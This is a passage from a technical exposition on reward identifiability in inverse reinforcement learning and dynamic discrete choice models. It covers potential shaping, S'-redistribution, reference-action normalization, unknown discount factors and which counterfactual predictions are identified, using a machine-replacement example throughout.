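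In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call such a change S'-redistribution, meaning any change to R(s,a,s') that preserves E[R(s,a,s') | s,a] for every state and action. They prove that, in a given environment, softmax behaviour determines a reward exactly up to S'-redistribution and potential shaping.

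This follows from the previous theorem. If two rewards, R and R', lead to the same softmax choices, their averages over next states must differ by an averaged shaping term with some potential Φ. Shaping R with this Φ gives a reward with the same averages as R', so any remaining difference between the shaped reward and R' is S'-redistribution.

S'-redistribution allows far more freedom than potential shaping. A reward R(s,a,s') has X²A entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. S'-redistribution must preserve one average for each of the XA state-action pairs, which leaves X − 1 free numbers per pair and XA(X − 1) altogether, whereas potential shaping adds only X.

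No nonzero change to the reward is both a shaping term and an S'-redistribution, so none is counted twice. If a shaping term were also an S'-redistribution, its average over next states would be zero for every state and action, so Φ(s) would equal βE[Φ(s') | s,a]. The largest absolute value of Φ could then be no more than β times itself, so Φ would have to be zero. The same argument shows that different potentials give different shaped rewards. Subtracting both kinds of freedom leaves X²A − XA(X − 1) − X = (A − 1)X, which is the number of free choice probabilities.

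For the machine, R(s,a,s') has eight entries and so eight degrees of freedom. S'-redistribution accounts for four of these and potential shaping for two, and the data determine the other two. With the 90 mileage intervals of the bus-engine study, there would be 16,200 degrees of freedom, of which S'-redistribution would account for 16,020 and potential shaping for 90.

Much of this freedom is trivial because it includes the rewards for transitions that never happen. In the machine example, all of it is trivial in this way, since each action has only one possible result. An analyst could give the owner a reward of a million for keeping a machine and finding it new the next period, and no decision would change. If rewards depend only on the state and action, as they do in the rest of the worked example, S'-redistribution disappears and only shaping remains.

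Cao and colleagues say that the more general rewards add no generality in a fixed environment, since one can always take averages. Skalse and Abate (2024) reply in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these rewards reveal important structure that the simpler analysis misses. Cao and colleagues are right about a fixed environment, but the additional structure matters once the transition law changes, because redistributing reward in a way that preserves the averages under one law usually changes them under another.

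Skalse and colleagues also show that if the analyst knew the whole function Q, the only remaining ambiguity would be S'-redistribution, because the Bellman equation would give the average reward for every state and action. Choices alone don't determine the level of Q in each state, which allows shaping. Actual records contain no choices in states that the agent never reaches, so the rewards in those states are free as well.

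The classification covers a second kind of noisy agent, which Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational. It also chooses by softmax but computes Q with the ordinary Bellman equation, so it makes random errors now but plans as if it will make none later. The same two kinds of change leave its behaviour unchanged. The analyst still has to distinguish the two kinds of agent, because confusing them changes the estimated rewards. If the analyst knows that keeping yields 1 and 0 but wrongly takes the owner for Boltzmann-rational, the estimated rewards for replacing are −1.93 and −3.93 instead of −2 and −4.

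### When only the best action is visible

Choice probabilities show how much better one action is than another. If an agent always takes its best action, we can infer only which action is best, so a much larger class of rewards is consistent with its behaviour.

Without shocks, the owner of the machine never replaces it. Let k_n and k_o be the rewards for keeping a new and an old machine. Keeping for ever is then worth 10k_o from an old machine and k_n + 9k_o from a new one. For keeping to be strictly better, the rewards for replacing need only satisfy

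r(new, replace) < 0.1k_n + 0.9k_o

r(old, replace) < −0.9k_n + 1.9k_o

The coefficients are those of the matrix A_a in the previous section. With softmax choices, the data also determined the gaps between the two sides as 2.1 and 3.1, but here the gaps can be any positive numbers. If keeping really yields 1 and 0, replacing an old machine could yield −1 or minus a million, and the owner would behave the same way.

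All four rewards can now vary independently within limits, whereas softmax behaviour left only two free numbers. In general, if the best action in every state is strictly better than the others, it stays the best after any small enough change to the AX rewards. Noiseless choices therefore rule out some regions of reward space but do not reduce the number of free dimensions.

The class also includes every positive rescaling, because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number preserves the inequalities. But if the size of the shocks is fixed, doubling the owner's rewards would lower the probability of replacing a new machine from 11.6% to 1.5%, and of replacing an old one from 4.6% to 0.2%.

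For a general environment, Skalse and colleagues describe the class as follows. A reward R' has the same optimal actions as R if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state and action,

E[R'(s,a,s') + βΨ(s') | s,a] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R. The function Ψ is the value function of R'. For the optimal actions, the condition is as strict as it was for softmax behaviour, but the other actions only have to be worse.

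This description assumes the analyst knows every optimal action, including any ties. Someone who sees a single optimal policy cannot tell whether the untried actions would have been just as good. In that case, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

Cao and colleagues suggest another easy explanation: give the observed action any positive reward and all the others zero. This works if the positive reward is the same in every state, because the observed action then earns the highest possible reward in every period. It can fail if the reward varies. Suppose keeping a new machine yields 100, keeping an old one yields 1 and replacing yields nothing. The owner would then replace every old machine to get another 100, whereas the observed owner keeps them.

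The two cases can differ little in practice. If the owner's rewards were ten times as large and the shocks no larger, the owner would replace a new machine about once in 1.3 billion opportunities. In theory, that probability still determines an exact difference in value, but no real record would contain such a replacement, so the analyst could infer little more than the inequality.

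## Whether the two describe the same freedom

Fixing the reference action's reward and choosing a potential each set one free number per state, and a short matrix calculation shows that both can produce the same set of rewards.

### A change of coordinates

If we stack the potential Φ over the states, its expected value next period under action a is the vector P_aΦ. Shaping therefore changes r_a by

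βP_aΦ − Φ = −(I − βP_a)Φ

In the econometric model, the rewards that fit the data satisfy r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, with A_a = (I − βP_a)(I − βP_J)^(-1). The vector b_a depends on the choice probabilities, the transitions and β, but not on any reward. An analyst who changes the assumed reference reward r_J by a vector δ must therefore change r_a by A_aδ.

Now let δ be the change that shaping makes to the reference reward, −(I − βP_J)Φ. Then

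A_aδ = −(I − βP_a)(I − βP_J)^(-1)(I − βP_J)Φ = −(I − βP_a)Φ

which is the change that shaping makes to r_a. So shaping always amounts to a change in the assumed reference reward. The reverse holds too, because I − βP_J is invertible: a given δ comes from the potential Φ = −(I − βP_J)^(-1)δ and from no other. Apart from its sign, this potential is the discounted total from collecting δ every period while always taking the reference action.

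The freedom that econometricians remove by fixing a reference reward is therefore the same freedom that potential shaping describes. The vectors δ and Φ are two sets of coordinates for it, and each choice of reference action supplies another set. For the machine, we can write the rewards met so far as changes from the owner's actual rewards, giving the figure for a new machine first and for an old one second:

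| Reward chosen | Potential Φ | Change in reward for keeping | Change in reward for replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping yields zero | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | −0.1, 0.9 |
| Replacing yields zero | −20, −22 | 0.2, 2.2 | 2, 4 |
| Restrictions of the bus-engine study | −8, −10 | −1, 1 | 0.8, 2.8 |
| Logarithm of the choice probability | 1.55, 0.47 | −1.12, −0.05 | −0.15, 0.92 |

Any one of the three numerical columns determines the other two.

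Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, give an equivalent formula without mentioning potentials. If the analyst changes the reference reward by δ, and the reference action is the same in every state, their formula changes the reward of action a by

δ + β(P_J − P_a)(I − βP_J)^(-1)δ

This is A_aδ again, since I − βP_a equals (I − βP_J) + β(P_J − P_a). The first term is the shift that would be enough in a static model. The second is needed because a and J lead to different states, and the change in the reference reward may be worth more in one than in the other.

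The reference action may also differ between states. We then build P_J by taking each state's row from the transition matrix of that state's reference action. The result is still a transition matrix, so the same algebra applies. For example, if the analyst sets the rewards for keeping a new machine and for replacing an old one to zero, the reward for keeping an old machine becomes 1.63 and the reward for replacing a new one becomes −0.63.

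### What the normalized reward measures

Kang describes the econometric rule as fixing the shaping potential by fiat. We can now say which potential it is. Setting the reference reward to zero means choosing δ = −r_J, so

Φ = (I − βP_J)^(-1) r_J = V^J

The potential is the reference value, the discounted reward from always taking action J. Shaping with it turns the reward of action a into

r(s,a) + βE[V^J(s') | s,a] − V^J(s)

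The first two terms give the value of taking a once and J from then on, and the last is the value of taking J from the start. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a difference an advantage, meaning the gain from departing from a policy for one step and then returning to it. The number an econometrician reports as the reward of action a is the advantage of a over the policy of always taking J.

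Suppose the analyst of the machine uses replacement as the reference action. Replacing a new machine every period yields −2 each time, which is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. An owner who starts with an old machine pays 4 once and then has a new one, which is worth −4 + 0.9 × (−20) = −22. The potential is therefore −20 for a new machine and −22 for an old one. The normalized rewards for keeping are

- new: 1 + 0.9 × (−22) − (−20) = 1.2
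- old: 0 + 0.9 × (−22) − (−22) = 2.2

The matrix A_keep gives the same answer. Its rows are (1.9, −0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), so A_keep r_J is −0.2 for a new machine and −2.2 for an old one. Subtracting these from the actual rewards of 1 and 0 leaves 1.2 and 2.2.

These figures reverse the owner's actual order if read as rewards, but they make sense as advantages. An owner who keeps a new machine for one period gets 1 instead of −2, a gain of 3, but then has to replace an old machine next period instead of a new one, which costs 2 more, or 1.8 after discounting. The net gain is 1.2. An owner who keeps an old machine gets 0 instead of −4 and loses the same 1.8 later, for a net gain of 2.2. Keeping the old machine has the larger advantage because it avoids the more expensive replacement.

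Nobody would follow the plan behind these numbers. Replacing every period is worth −20, whereas the owner's actual behaviour is worth 1.55 starting from a new machine. The shocks do not enter V^J, because an owner committed to one action cannot respond to them and their mean is zero.

Every reward in the equivalence class gives an action the same advantage over always taking J, because shaping with any Φ lowers the value of "a once, then J" and the value of "always J" by the same Φ(s). The data therefore identify this advantage without any assumption about what J yields. The values 1.2 and 2.2 are correct as advantages for any owner who makes these choices, but they are correct as rewards only if replacing yields nothing.

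This also explains the low or negative entry costs that Kalouptsidi and colleagues found after setting the scrap value to zero in their model of firms entering and leaving a market. Suppose the true scrap value a firm gets when it leaves is 10 in all market conditions, the discount factor is 0.9, and the analyst sets the scrap value to zero. The reference action is to be out of the market, so V^J is 10 for a firm that is in and 0 for one that is out. Shaping with this potential adds 9 − 10 = −1 to the reward for staying in and 9 to the reward for entering.

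The first change is the interest the firm gives up by keeping its plant for another period, and it makes the estimated fixed cost too high by 1. The payoffs from entering and staying in differ only by the entry cost, and the gap between them has changed by 10, so the estimated entry cost is too low by the whole scrap value. If the true entry cost is 8, the analyst will estimate −2, which is the correct net cost of entering for a firm that can get 10 back when it leaves.

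### Shifts that change nothing and shifts that do

An agent that compares actions within a state makes the same choice when the same amount is added to all of them, but it matters whether that amount is added to their values or to their rewards.

Adding the same number c(s) to Q(s,a) for every action in state s doesn't change the choice probabilities, because the softmax rule uses only differences between the Q values in a state. The state's value V(s) also rises by c(s), so the rewards that produce the new Q values are r_a + c − βP_a c, where βP_a c is the discounted expected increase in the next state's value. This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −c.

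Adding c(s) to every action's *reward* leaves out that last part. These shifts also have one free number per state, so they form a third family of the same dimension as the other two, but in general a different one. Such a shift is harmless only if shaping could have produced it, which requires some Φ with

c = (I − βP_a)Φ for every action a

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so if β is above zero, the expected value of Φ next period, P_aΦ, cannot depend on it either.

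Every shift c meets this condition in the two cases where plain subtraction works. When β is zero, Φ = c. When all actions share one transition matrix P, Φ = (I − βP)^(-1)c. A constant c meets the condition in any model, with Φ = c/(1 − β) in every state.

An intermediate case arises when the state includes the season as well as the machine's age. The owner cannot influence the season, so a potential that depends only on the season has the same expected value whatever the owner does. If every action yields an extra 5 in winter, the owner's choices stay the same. An extra 5 for every action when the machine is new would change them, because the owner can influence whether the machine is new.

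In the two-state machine, the owner's choice determines the next state. Keeping leads to an old machine and replacing leads to a new one, so the condition requires Φ(old) = Φ(new), and only constant shifts are harmless. Kang uses the same condition for rewards that depend on the state alone. Such rewards are identified up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials satisfy the condition.

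An analyst who applies the static practice by subtracting the reward for replacing from the rewards of both actions gets 0 for replacing, 3 for keeping a new machine and 4 for keeping an old one. Solving the soft Bellman equation with these rewards gives a probability of 0.980 for keeping a new machine and 0.993 for keeping an old one, while the actual probabilities are 0.884 and 0.954.

Subtracting the reward for keeping, as in the earlier section on reference actions, gave different wrong probabilities, so the owner's predicted behavior under plain subtraction depends on which action is the reference. When replacement is the reference, plain subtraction omits the 1.8 that lowers 3 and 4 to 1.2 and 2.2.

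Chou (2016), in *Identification and Linear Estimation of General Dynamic Programming Discrete Choice Models*, traces the zero-reward rule to this analogy with static choice. Chou fixes the reward of one action in only one state. In the stationary model used here, this removes only the freedom to add a constant to every reward. The other X − 1 numbers remain open, and Chou adds assumptions to determine them.

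Chou objects that setting the reference reward to zero in every state distorts the effect of today's choice on future rewards. This is true of the rewards themselves, as the reversed order of 1.2 and 2.2 shows. But in the environment that generated the data, the changes in the other rewards exactly offset the distortion, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

### When the class is larger than either description

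The algebra that turns δ into Φ uses only the transition matrices and a discount factor below one, not the data. But for this shared family to contain every reward that fits the data, the analyst must know the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, including its scale. The agent must also take every action with positive probability in every state, and the reward must have the form r(s,a). When one of these conditions fails, the two descriptions usually still agree, but both omit some rewards that fit the data.

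#### An unknown discount factor

Magnac and Thesmar's theorem implies that choices alone do not identify β. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, also trace this result to Rust's 1994 chapter. Charles Manski had already shown in 1993 that any dynamic model is observationally equivalent to a static one with β = 0.

Abbring and Daljord prove the general result by construction. With the reference reward set to zero, the three-step recovery gives rewards that fit the data perfectly for every β in [0, 1).

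If the reward for replacing the machine is set to zero, the reward for keeping it is 2.03 − 0.92β when it is new and 3.03 − 0.92β when it is old, where β is the discount factor. A β of 0.9 gives the familiar 1.2 and 2.2. An owner with a β of 0.5 and rewards of 1.57 and 2.57 would make the same choices, and so would one who ignores the future and gets 2.03 and 3.03. If the reward for keeping is set to zero instead, the rewards for replacing are −2.03 − 0.08β and −3.03 − 0.08β, which hardly depend on β.

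The difference arises because the two rules imply different values for having a new machine next period instead of an old one. When keeping yields zero, a new machine is worth only 0.08 more, so the discount factor has little effect. It appears to be worth 0.92 less when replacing yields zero. If an analyst tries several discount factors and the estimates barely change, this therefore reflects the choice of reference action rather than the owner's patience.

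Potential shaping holds β fixed, so it does not include moving from one β to another. Each β has its own equivalence class with X free numbers, and an unknown β adds one more. Abbring and Daljord note that researchers usually fix β at a plausible value such as 0.95.

To estimate β, an analyst needs an additional restriction. Abbring and Daljord study the assumption that two rewards are equal, for example that an action yields the same reward in two states with different implications for the future. If the agent behaves differently in those states, those implications must be the reason, and the size of the difference in behavior provides information about β. The assumption gives one equation in which β is the only unknown.

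That equation can have several solutions because the discount factor β affects both how much the agent cares about the future and how much the future differs between the two states. An agent who cares little about a large difference can behave like one who cares a lot about a small difference. In one of the paper's numerical examples, β = 0.34 and β = 0.95 both satisfy the equation.

Magnac and Thesmar proposed a different restriction, that the difference in value between "a now, J next" and "J now, J next" is the same in two states. This gives a linear equation whose only solution in the same example is 0.31. Abbring and Daljord object that it is hard to think of circumstances in which two such differences would be equal, whereas people can reasonably judge whether two immediate rewards are equal.

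Neither restriction helps with the two-state machine. The formulas above imply that keeping an old machine yields 1 more than keeping a new one whatever β is, so the analyst cannot assume that these rewards are equal. Abbring and Daljord mention this limitation for any model with two actions, two states and a reference reward of zero. If the other action yields the same reward in both states, the agent has no reason to behave differently in them.

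The method also relies on the reference reward. The main results are for a reference reward of zero, but the method still works if the reward is known up to a constant. If the reward varies between states in an unknown way, the equation for β also contains those unknown values.

#### Unknown shocks

The two descriptions match even if the shocks do not follow a Gumbel distribution. The model in Kalouptsidi and colleagues' paper allows any known continuous distribution that puts no limit on the size of the shocks, and only the formula for ψ_a changes with the distribution. Two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities still have the same ψ terms. These terms cancel as the logarithms did in the softmax proof, so the rewards again differ by potential shaping.

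The distribution assumed for the owner's shocks affects which equivalence class the analyst infers. Suppose the analyst assumed normal shocks instead of Gumbel shocks, with the same variance. With the reward for keeping set to zero, the observed probabilities would give rewards for replacing of −2.23 and −3.12 instead of −2.10 and −3.10. Both distributions fit the data equally well.

An unknown scale adds one more free number. If the shocks are σ times as large, the ψ terms and b_a are σ times as large too, so

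r_a = A_a r_J + σb_a

If the reference reward is zero, the scale multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. For example, doubling the shocks turns −2.1 and −3.1 into −4.2 and −6.2. An analyst who knows only that the reference reward is zero can still trust the signs and ratios of the normalized rewards.

With any other reference reward, the size of the shocks can change the ratio between inferred rewards. Suppose accounts show that keeping the machine yields 1 when it is new and 0 when it is old, in some unit of money. Then replacing it yields 0.1 − 2.1σ when new and −0.9 − 3.1σ when old, where σ is the size of the shocks in that unit. Replacing the old machine costs twice as much as replacing the new one at σ = 1, but only about 1.7 times as much at σ = 2.

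Abbring and Daljord report a result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that if the analyst knows almost nothing about the distribution, even assuming a parametric formula for the rewards does not narrow down β, which could be any value between zero and one. Chen (2017), in *Identification of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models with Nonparametric Distribution of Unobservables*, gives conditions under which an analyst who assumes a parametric formula for the reward of one action does not need to know the distribution.

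#### Actions that never occur

The formulas use the logarithm of each choice probability, so every probability must be positive. Kang points out that softmax guarantees this as long as the action values are finite. If an agent never takes some action, the data give only an upper limit on that action's reward, as with agents that always take the best action.

Finite records cause problems more often. The owner replaces an old machine 4.6% of the time, so an analyst who observes twenty decisions about old machines has a 39% chance of seeing no replacement at all. The estimated replacement probability is then zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity.

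The choice of reference action determines how many of the estimated rewards are infinite. If keeping is the reference, only the reward for replacing an old machine becomes minus infinity. The reward for replacing a new one stays finite, at about −2.15 if the other probabilities are accurate. If replacing is the reference, the missing replacements make the value of an old machine infinite. That value enters the reward for keeping a machine of either age, so the estimate becomes minus infinity for keeping a new machine and plus infinity for keeping an old one.

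With exact probabilities, all reference actions lead to the same equivalence class. With estimated probabilities, sampling error makes it safer to choose an action that the agent takes often in every state, but this has no bearing on whether that action's reward is actually zero.

#### Rewards of another form

If the reward may depend on the next state, S'-redistribution adds freedom that neither δ nor Φ describes. Setting R(s,J,s') to zero for every pair of states removes the potential and the reference action's redistribution, but redistribution remains possible for the other actions, leaving (A − 1)X(X − 1) free numbers. The machine has two such numbers, both for transitions that never happen.

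Many machine-learning models restrict the reward to a function r(s) of the state alone. All actions in a given state then have the same reward, so setting the reference action's reward to zero in every state sets every reward to zero. The rule therefore no longer picks one member of each equivalence class. It implies that the agent is indifferent between all actions, which contradicts any data in which the agent favours one. Potential shaping still describes the freedom in the reward, but only for potentials that keep the reward independent of the action, which are the ones that satisfied the condition for harmless shifts.

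### Horizons that end

Everything so far assumed an infinite horizon with unchanging rewards. Many economic models end at a known date, such as retirement, and let the rewards vary over time. The potential then needs a date as well, and shaping becomes

r_t(s,a) + βE[Φ_{t+1}(s') | s,a] − Φ_t(s)

with Φ equal to zero after the last date T, since nothing happens then that could compensate for it.

The match with the reference action still holds. Shaping changes the reference reward by δ_T = −Φ_T at the last date and by δ_t = βP_JΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t at earlier dates. An analyst can recover every Φ_t from the δ's by working backwards from T, even if β equals one. There are now X free numbers for each date. Knowing the reference reward only at the last date fixes only Φ_T, which is why Magnac and Thesmar require an assumption for every period.

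Arcidiacono and Miller call the discount factor β "purely cosmetic" in finite-horizon models and set it to one without loss of generality. Rewards that may differ freely between dates can absorb any discount factor, so this is another form of the familiar result that β is not identified.

A process can also end in a terminal state instead of at a final date, as when the owner sells the machine and leaves the business for good. If the model includes no reward for being out of business, the potential of that state must be zero. A potential of 5 would add 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for selling, and the owner would sell more often. If the model does include a reward for each period out of business, shaping lowers it by 0.5 a period, which has a discounted total of 5. Because the first of those periods comes one period after the sale, this total is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 at the time of the sale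 and exactly cancels the amount added to the reward for selling.

Records often end before the agent's horizon. The potential just after the last recorded date is then unknown instead of zero, and setting the reference reward to zero at every recorded date does not determine it. Arcidiacono and Miller show that this leaves at most X − 1 values undetermined, where X is the number of states the agent can reach at that point. One is subtracted because adding a constant to the final potential changes no normalized reward.

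One number remains undetermined for the machine. When replacement is the reference action, this number affects only the rewards at the last recorded date. Replacement always makes the machine new, so the condition Φ_t = βP_JΦ_{t+1} gives both ages the same potential at that date, and a potential that is equal across ages does not affect earlier rewards. Arcidiacono and Miller obtain the same result for all actions that restart a cycle or end the process.

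The zero-reward rule becomes riskier when the horizon is finite but the analyst assumes that rewards are the same at every date. Economists like this assumption because it seems to identify the discount factor β. Choices at the last date are static, so they reveal differences between rewards, and choices one date earlier then show how much the future counts. Abbring and Daljord formalise this argument, again with the reference reward at zero.

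Suppose the owner of the machine retires after a known last period, with the same rewards as before and β = 0.9. In the last period, the log-odds of keeping are 3 for a new machine and 4 for an old one. One period earlier they are 2.07 and 3.07, because a new machine is now worth having for the final period. An analyst who sets keeping to zero infers from the last period that replacing yields −3 and −4. Entering the final period with a new machine instead of an old one is then worth 0.03, and the discount factor would have to be about 30 to explain why the log-odds are 0.93 lower one period earlier. If the analyst sets replacing to zero instead, a new machine seems to be worth 0.97 less than an old one, and the implied discount factor is −0.96.

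Both answers are absurd because the zero-reward rule is no longer a free choice. Shaping would normally make up for a wrong reference reward, but here it must also keep the rewards the same at every date. For the machine, the only potentials that do so add a constant to every reward, so an analyst who knows β can recover the rewards up to that constant. A reference reward that varies with age therefore cannot be set to zero in both states. Abbring and Daljord warn that a false restriction can push estimates outside their possible range. Here an analyst can detect the error from the absurd answers, but in the infinite-horizon model the same wrong zeros fit the data perfectly.

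## Predictions that do and do not depend on the normalization

In the infinite-horizon model, a wrong reference reward doesn't affect the analyst's description of past choices, but it can distort predictions about the effect of a change. An analyst who wrongly sets the owner's reward for keeping the machine to zero will still predict the response to some policies exactly, but will get others badly wrong. The analyst can usually work out in advance which predictions the error will affect.

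### One answer from every reward

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) defines a counterfactual as any known function of a model's unknowns. The data can determine a counterfactual's value only if the function is constant on every equivalence class, meaning every set of rewards that the data cannot distinguish. If two rewards in the same class give different values, the data cannot determine which value is correct.

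In this model, a prediction is identified if it takes the same value for every reward in the equivalence class. The class contains every reward that fits the choice probabilities, so an analyst can compute such a prediction from any member. In some other models, a prediction that doesn't depend on the normalization can still be unidentified for other reasons.

Gao uses temperature to show what goes wrong otherwise. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. The amount of warming is the same in all three cases, but the percentage depends on where the scale has its zero.

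The rewards in an equivalence class differ only by potential shaping, so it is enough to check what a policy does to a shaping term. Checking the rewards one by one would be impossible because the class is infinite.

### What a policy does to a potential

Kalouptsidi and colleagues derive the exact condition for a very broad family of changes. The simplest useful case is an affine change to each action's reward, which replaces r_a with H_a r_a + g_a. The matrix H_a and the vector g_a contain numbers that the analyst knows in advance. The data identify behaviour after the change if and only if

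H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J for every action a

where Ã_a is the matrix A_a recalculated with the transitions and discount factor of the changed environment. No rewards or choice probabilities appear in the condition, so the analyst can check it from the transitions alone.

The condition has a simple meaning in terms of potentials. Take two rewards that fit the data equally well because one is the other shaped with Φ. For action a they differ by −(I − βP_a)Φ. After the policy they differ by −H_a(I − βP_a)Φ, since g_a is the same for both and cancels. They predict the same behaviour in the new environment exactly when this difference is a shaping term there too. So there must be a new potential Φ̃ with

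H_a(I − βP_a)Φ = (I − β̃P̃_a)Φ̃ for every action a

where the tildes mark the new environment. For the reference action, this equation gives

Φ̃ = (I − β̃P̃_J)^(-1) H_J (I − βP_J)Φ

Substituting this Φ̃ into the equation for action a and requiring equality for every Φ gives H_a(I − βP_a) = Ã_a H_J(I − βP_J). Multiplying on the right by (I − βP_J)^(-1) gives the published condition. In other words, a policy is safe if it maps every shaping direction of the old environment to a shaping direction of the new one. The same reasoning applies to affine changes in which one action's new reward depends on another action's old reward, though the formula is longer.

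Neither g_a nor the distribution of the shocks affects the condition. For example, an analyst could use any reward in the class to predict what the owner would do if the shocks became normal instead of Gumbel.

The condition is harder to meet for nonlinear changes. The general theorem replaces H_a with the derivatives of the change, and the condition must then hold at every reward that fits the data. For example, if a dealer capped the owner's cost of any replacement at 3, the true reward for replacing an old machine would rise by 1, from −4 to −3, but the normalized reward would rise by only 0.1, from −3.1 to −3.

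From here on the transitions and the discount factor stay as they were, so Ã_a equals A_a. Changes in the transitions need separate treatment.

### Fixed amounts

If a policy only adds known amounts to the rewards, H_a is the identity matrix for every action. The new potential then equals the old one, and the condition always holds.

If the government pays the owner 1 for each replacement, the true rewards for replacing become −1 and −3. Solving the soft Bellman equation, the probability of keeping a machine falls from 0.884 to 0.715 for a new machine and from 0.954 to 0.872 for an old one. An analyst who has set the reward for keeping to zero instead adds 1 to replacement rewards of −2.1 and −3.1, and gets the same two probabilities.

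Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain the agreement by comparing two plans, always replacing the machine and always keeping it. Without the shocks, always replacing is worth 21 less than always keeping if the owner starts with a new machine, and 22 less if the owner starts with an old one. Shaping lowers the value of both plans equally, so these gaps are the same for every reward that fits the data. Together with the transitions, the discount factor and the shock distribution, the gaps determine the choice probabilities. A subsidy of 1 per replacement is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to an owner who always replaces, so it narrows the gaps to 11 and 12. The analyst needs to know nothing else about the rewards to predict choices under the subsidy.

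Victor Aguirregabiria established this result in 2010 for finite-horizon models with two actions, and others later extended it to infinite horizons and to more actions. It covers many real policies. Kalouptsidi and colleagues mention studies of a college tuition subsidy, of payments for scrapping old cars, and of bonuses for teachers in rural India that depend on how many classes they attend.

The analyst must be able to state the added amount without first estimating the rewards. Otherwise, any change would count as an addition, since it adds the new reward minus the old one. The amount must also be in units of the shocks, so a $500 subsidy is a known amount only if the analyst knows how many dollars one unit is worth.

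Multiplying every reward by the same number λ is also safe, because the new potential is λΦ. Doubling the owner's actual rewards therefore has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the normalized ones.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that an affine change to the rewards leaves behaviour identified for all transition matrices only if it consists of known additions, a common rescaling, and possibly one further number added to every reward in every state. That number may depend on the unknown rewards, but it does not affect choices. Any other affine change leaves behaviour identified only for particular transition matrices.

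### Percentages

Now suppose the government cuts the cost of replacement by 10% instead of paying a fixed sum. The true rewards for replacing rise from −2 and −4 to −1.8 and −3.6, and the keep probabilities fall to 0.862 and 0.933. An analyst who has set the reward for replacing to zero will take 10% of zero and predict no change. Other normalizations give other wrong answers:

| Rewards used | Keep probability after a subsidy of 1 (new, old) | Keep probability after a 10% cut (new, old) |
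|---|---|---|
| The owner's actual rewards | 0.715, 0.872 | 0.862, 0.933 |
| Keeping yields zero | 0.715, 0.872 | 0.860, 0.938 |
| Replacing yields zero | 0.715, 0.872 | 0.884, 0.954 |
| Restrictions of the bus-engine study | 0.715, 0.872 | 0.870, 0.948 |

The second row is close to the truth only because −2.1 and −3.1 happen to be fairly near −2 and −4. The error could be large with a different owner.

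The prediction fails because no nonzero potential satisfies the equations for both actions. The policy does not change the reward for keeping, so the new potential would have to equal the old one, Φ. The equation for replacement then becomes 0.9(I − βP_a)Φ = (I − βP_a)Φ, which holds only if Φ is zero.

The owner's choices alone give no information about the response to the cut. The rewards for replacing could be any two numbers, as long as the rewards for keeping adjust to match. Ten per cent of the rewards for replacing could therefore also be any two numbers, and adding these to the original rewards could produce any pair of probabilities between zero and one. An analyst can't say anything about the response without some knowledge of the actual cost, even if only that it is positive. If the analyst knows the cost exactly, the cut becomes a fixed amount and the owner's choices determine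 the response.

A prediction does not depend on the normalization if the rewards for all actions change by the same percentage in every state. If the percentage varies by state, Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that any state with a percentage of its own must have the same transition probabilities under every action for the prediction to remain independent of the normalization. Changing both rewards for a new machine by 10% while leaving those for an old machine unchanged fails this condition, because keeping and replacing lead to different machines.

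Rust's best-known prediction is a demand curve for engine replacement, which he traced by varying the replacement cost in his estimated model. If we read those variations as percentage changes, the curve depends on his assumption that the cost does not vary with mileage. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that without this assumption, the effect of a proportional increase in the cost, as might follow from higher wages for mechanics, is not identified. By the argument for subsidies, the effect of a fixed tax on each new engine would still be identified, provided that the analyst could express the tax in units of the shocks.

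### Removing, adding and swapping

If banning an action leaves the states and the other actions' transitions unchanged, the shaping terms for those actions don't change either, so rewards that were equivalent before the ban remain equivalent after it. Economists have used such bans to study what people would do without social security, or without access to medical care in the first days of an illness. In some models, a ban also removes states, for instance when the state records the previous action. The transitions then change too, and the analyst has to check how the model reassigns the probability of reaching the removed states.

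Predicting what happens when an action is added is much less safe, even if the new action's reward is known. For example, a repair might cost the owner 1.5 at either age, make the machine new next period, and have its own independent shock. Under the true rewards, the owner repairs 13.6% of new machines and 31.3% of old ones. The model that sets the reward for keeping to zero predicts 17.3% and 18.4%. Knowing the cost of repair helps little without knowing the rewards of the other actions, and the normalized model misjudges how much the owner would gain by having a new machine.

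The existing actions determine the potential Φ, so a prediction about a new action is independent of the normalization only if the new action's reward changes by the shaping term for the same Φ whenever theirs do. The simplest case where this holds is a new action that is a mixture of existing ones. For example, if the owner could let a dealer toss a coin and replace the machine on heads, the reward and transition probabilities would be the averages of those for keeping and replacing it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compare this to forecasting demand for a new product, which is possible when its attributes combine those of products already on sale.

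Economists also ask how one group would behave with another group's rewards. Each group has its own unknown potential. If the first group receives all of the second group's rewards and both face the same transitions, only the second group's potential matters, and the prediction does not depend on the normalization. If the first group receives the second group's reward for only one action, its new rewards mix two unrelated potentials and the prediction is not identified. Studies that swap only entry costs between markets have this problem, including one that predicted how dentists in areas short of health professionals would behave with the entry costs found elsewhere.

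### Who gains, and by how much

Shaping lowers the value of each state by Φ(s), so the data never identify the level of welfare. The welfare gain from a policy is the new value minus the old one, so if the policy turns Φ into Φ̃, shaping changes the gain by Φ(s) − Φ̃(s). If a policy's effect on behaviour is identified, its welfare gain is therefore identified exactly when the policy leaves Φ unchanged. This agrees with the condition that Kalouptsidi and colleagues add for welfare.

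A fixed subsidy meets the condition. The payment of 1 per replacement is worth 1.02 to an owner who starts with a new machine and 0.90 to one who starts with an old machine, whichever reward the analyst uses. Under the new choice probabilities, the government would pay the owner who starts with a new machine an expected discounted total of 1.67, considerably more than the 1.02 the owner gains.

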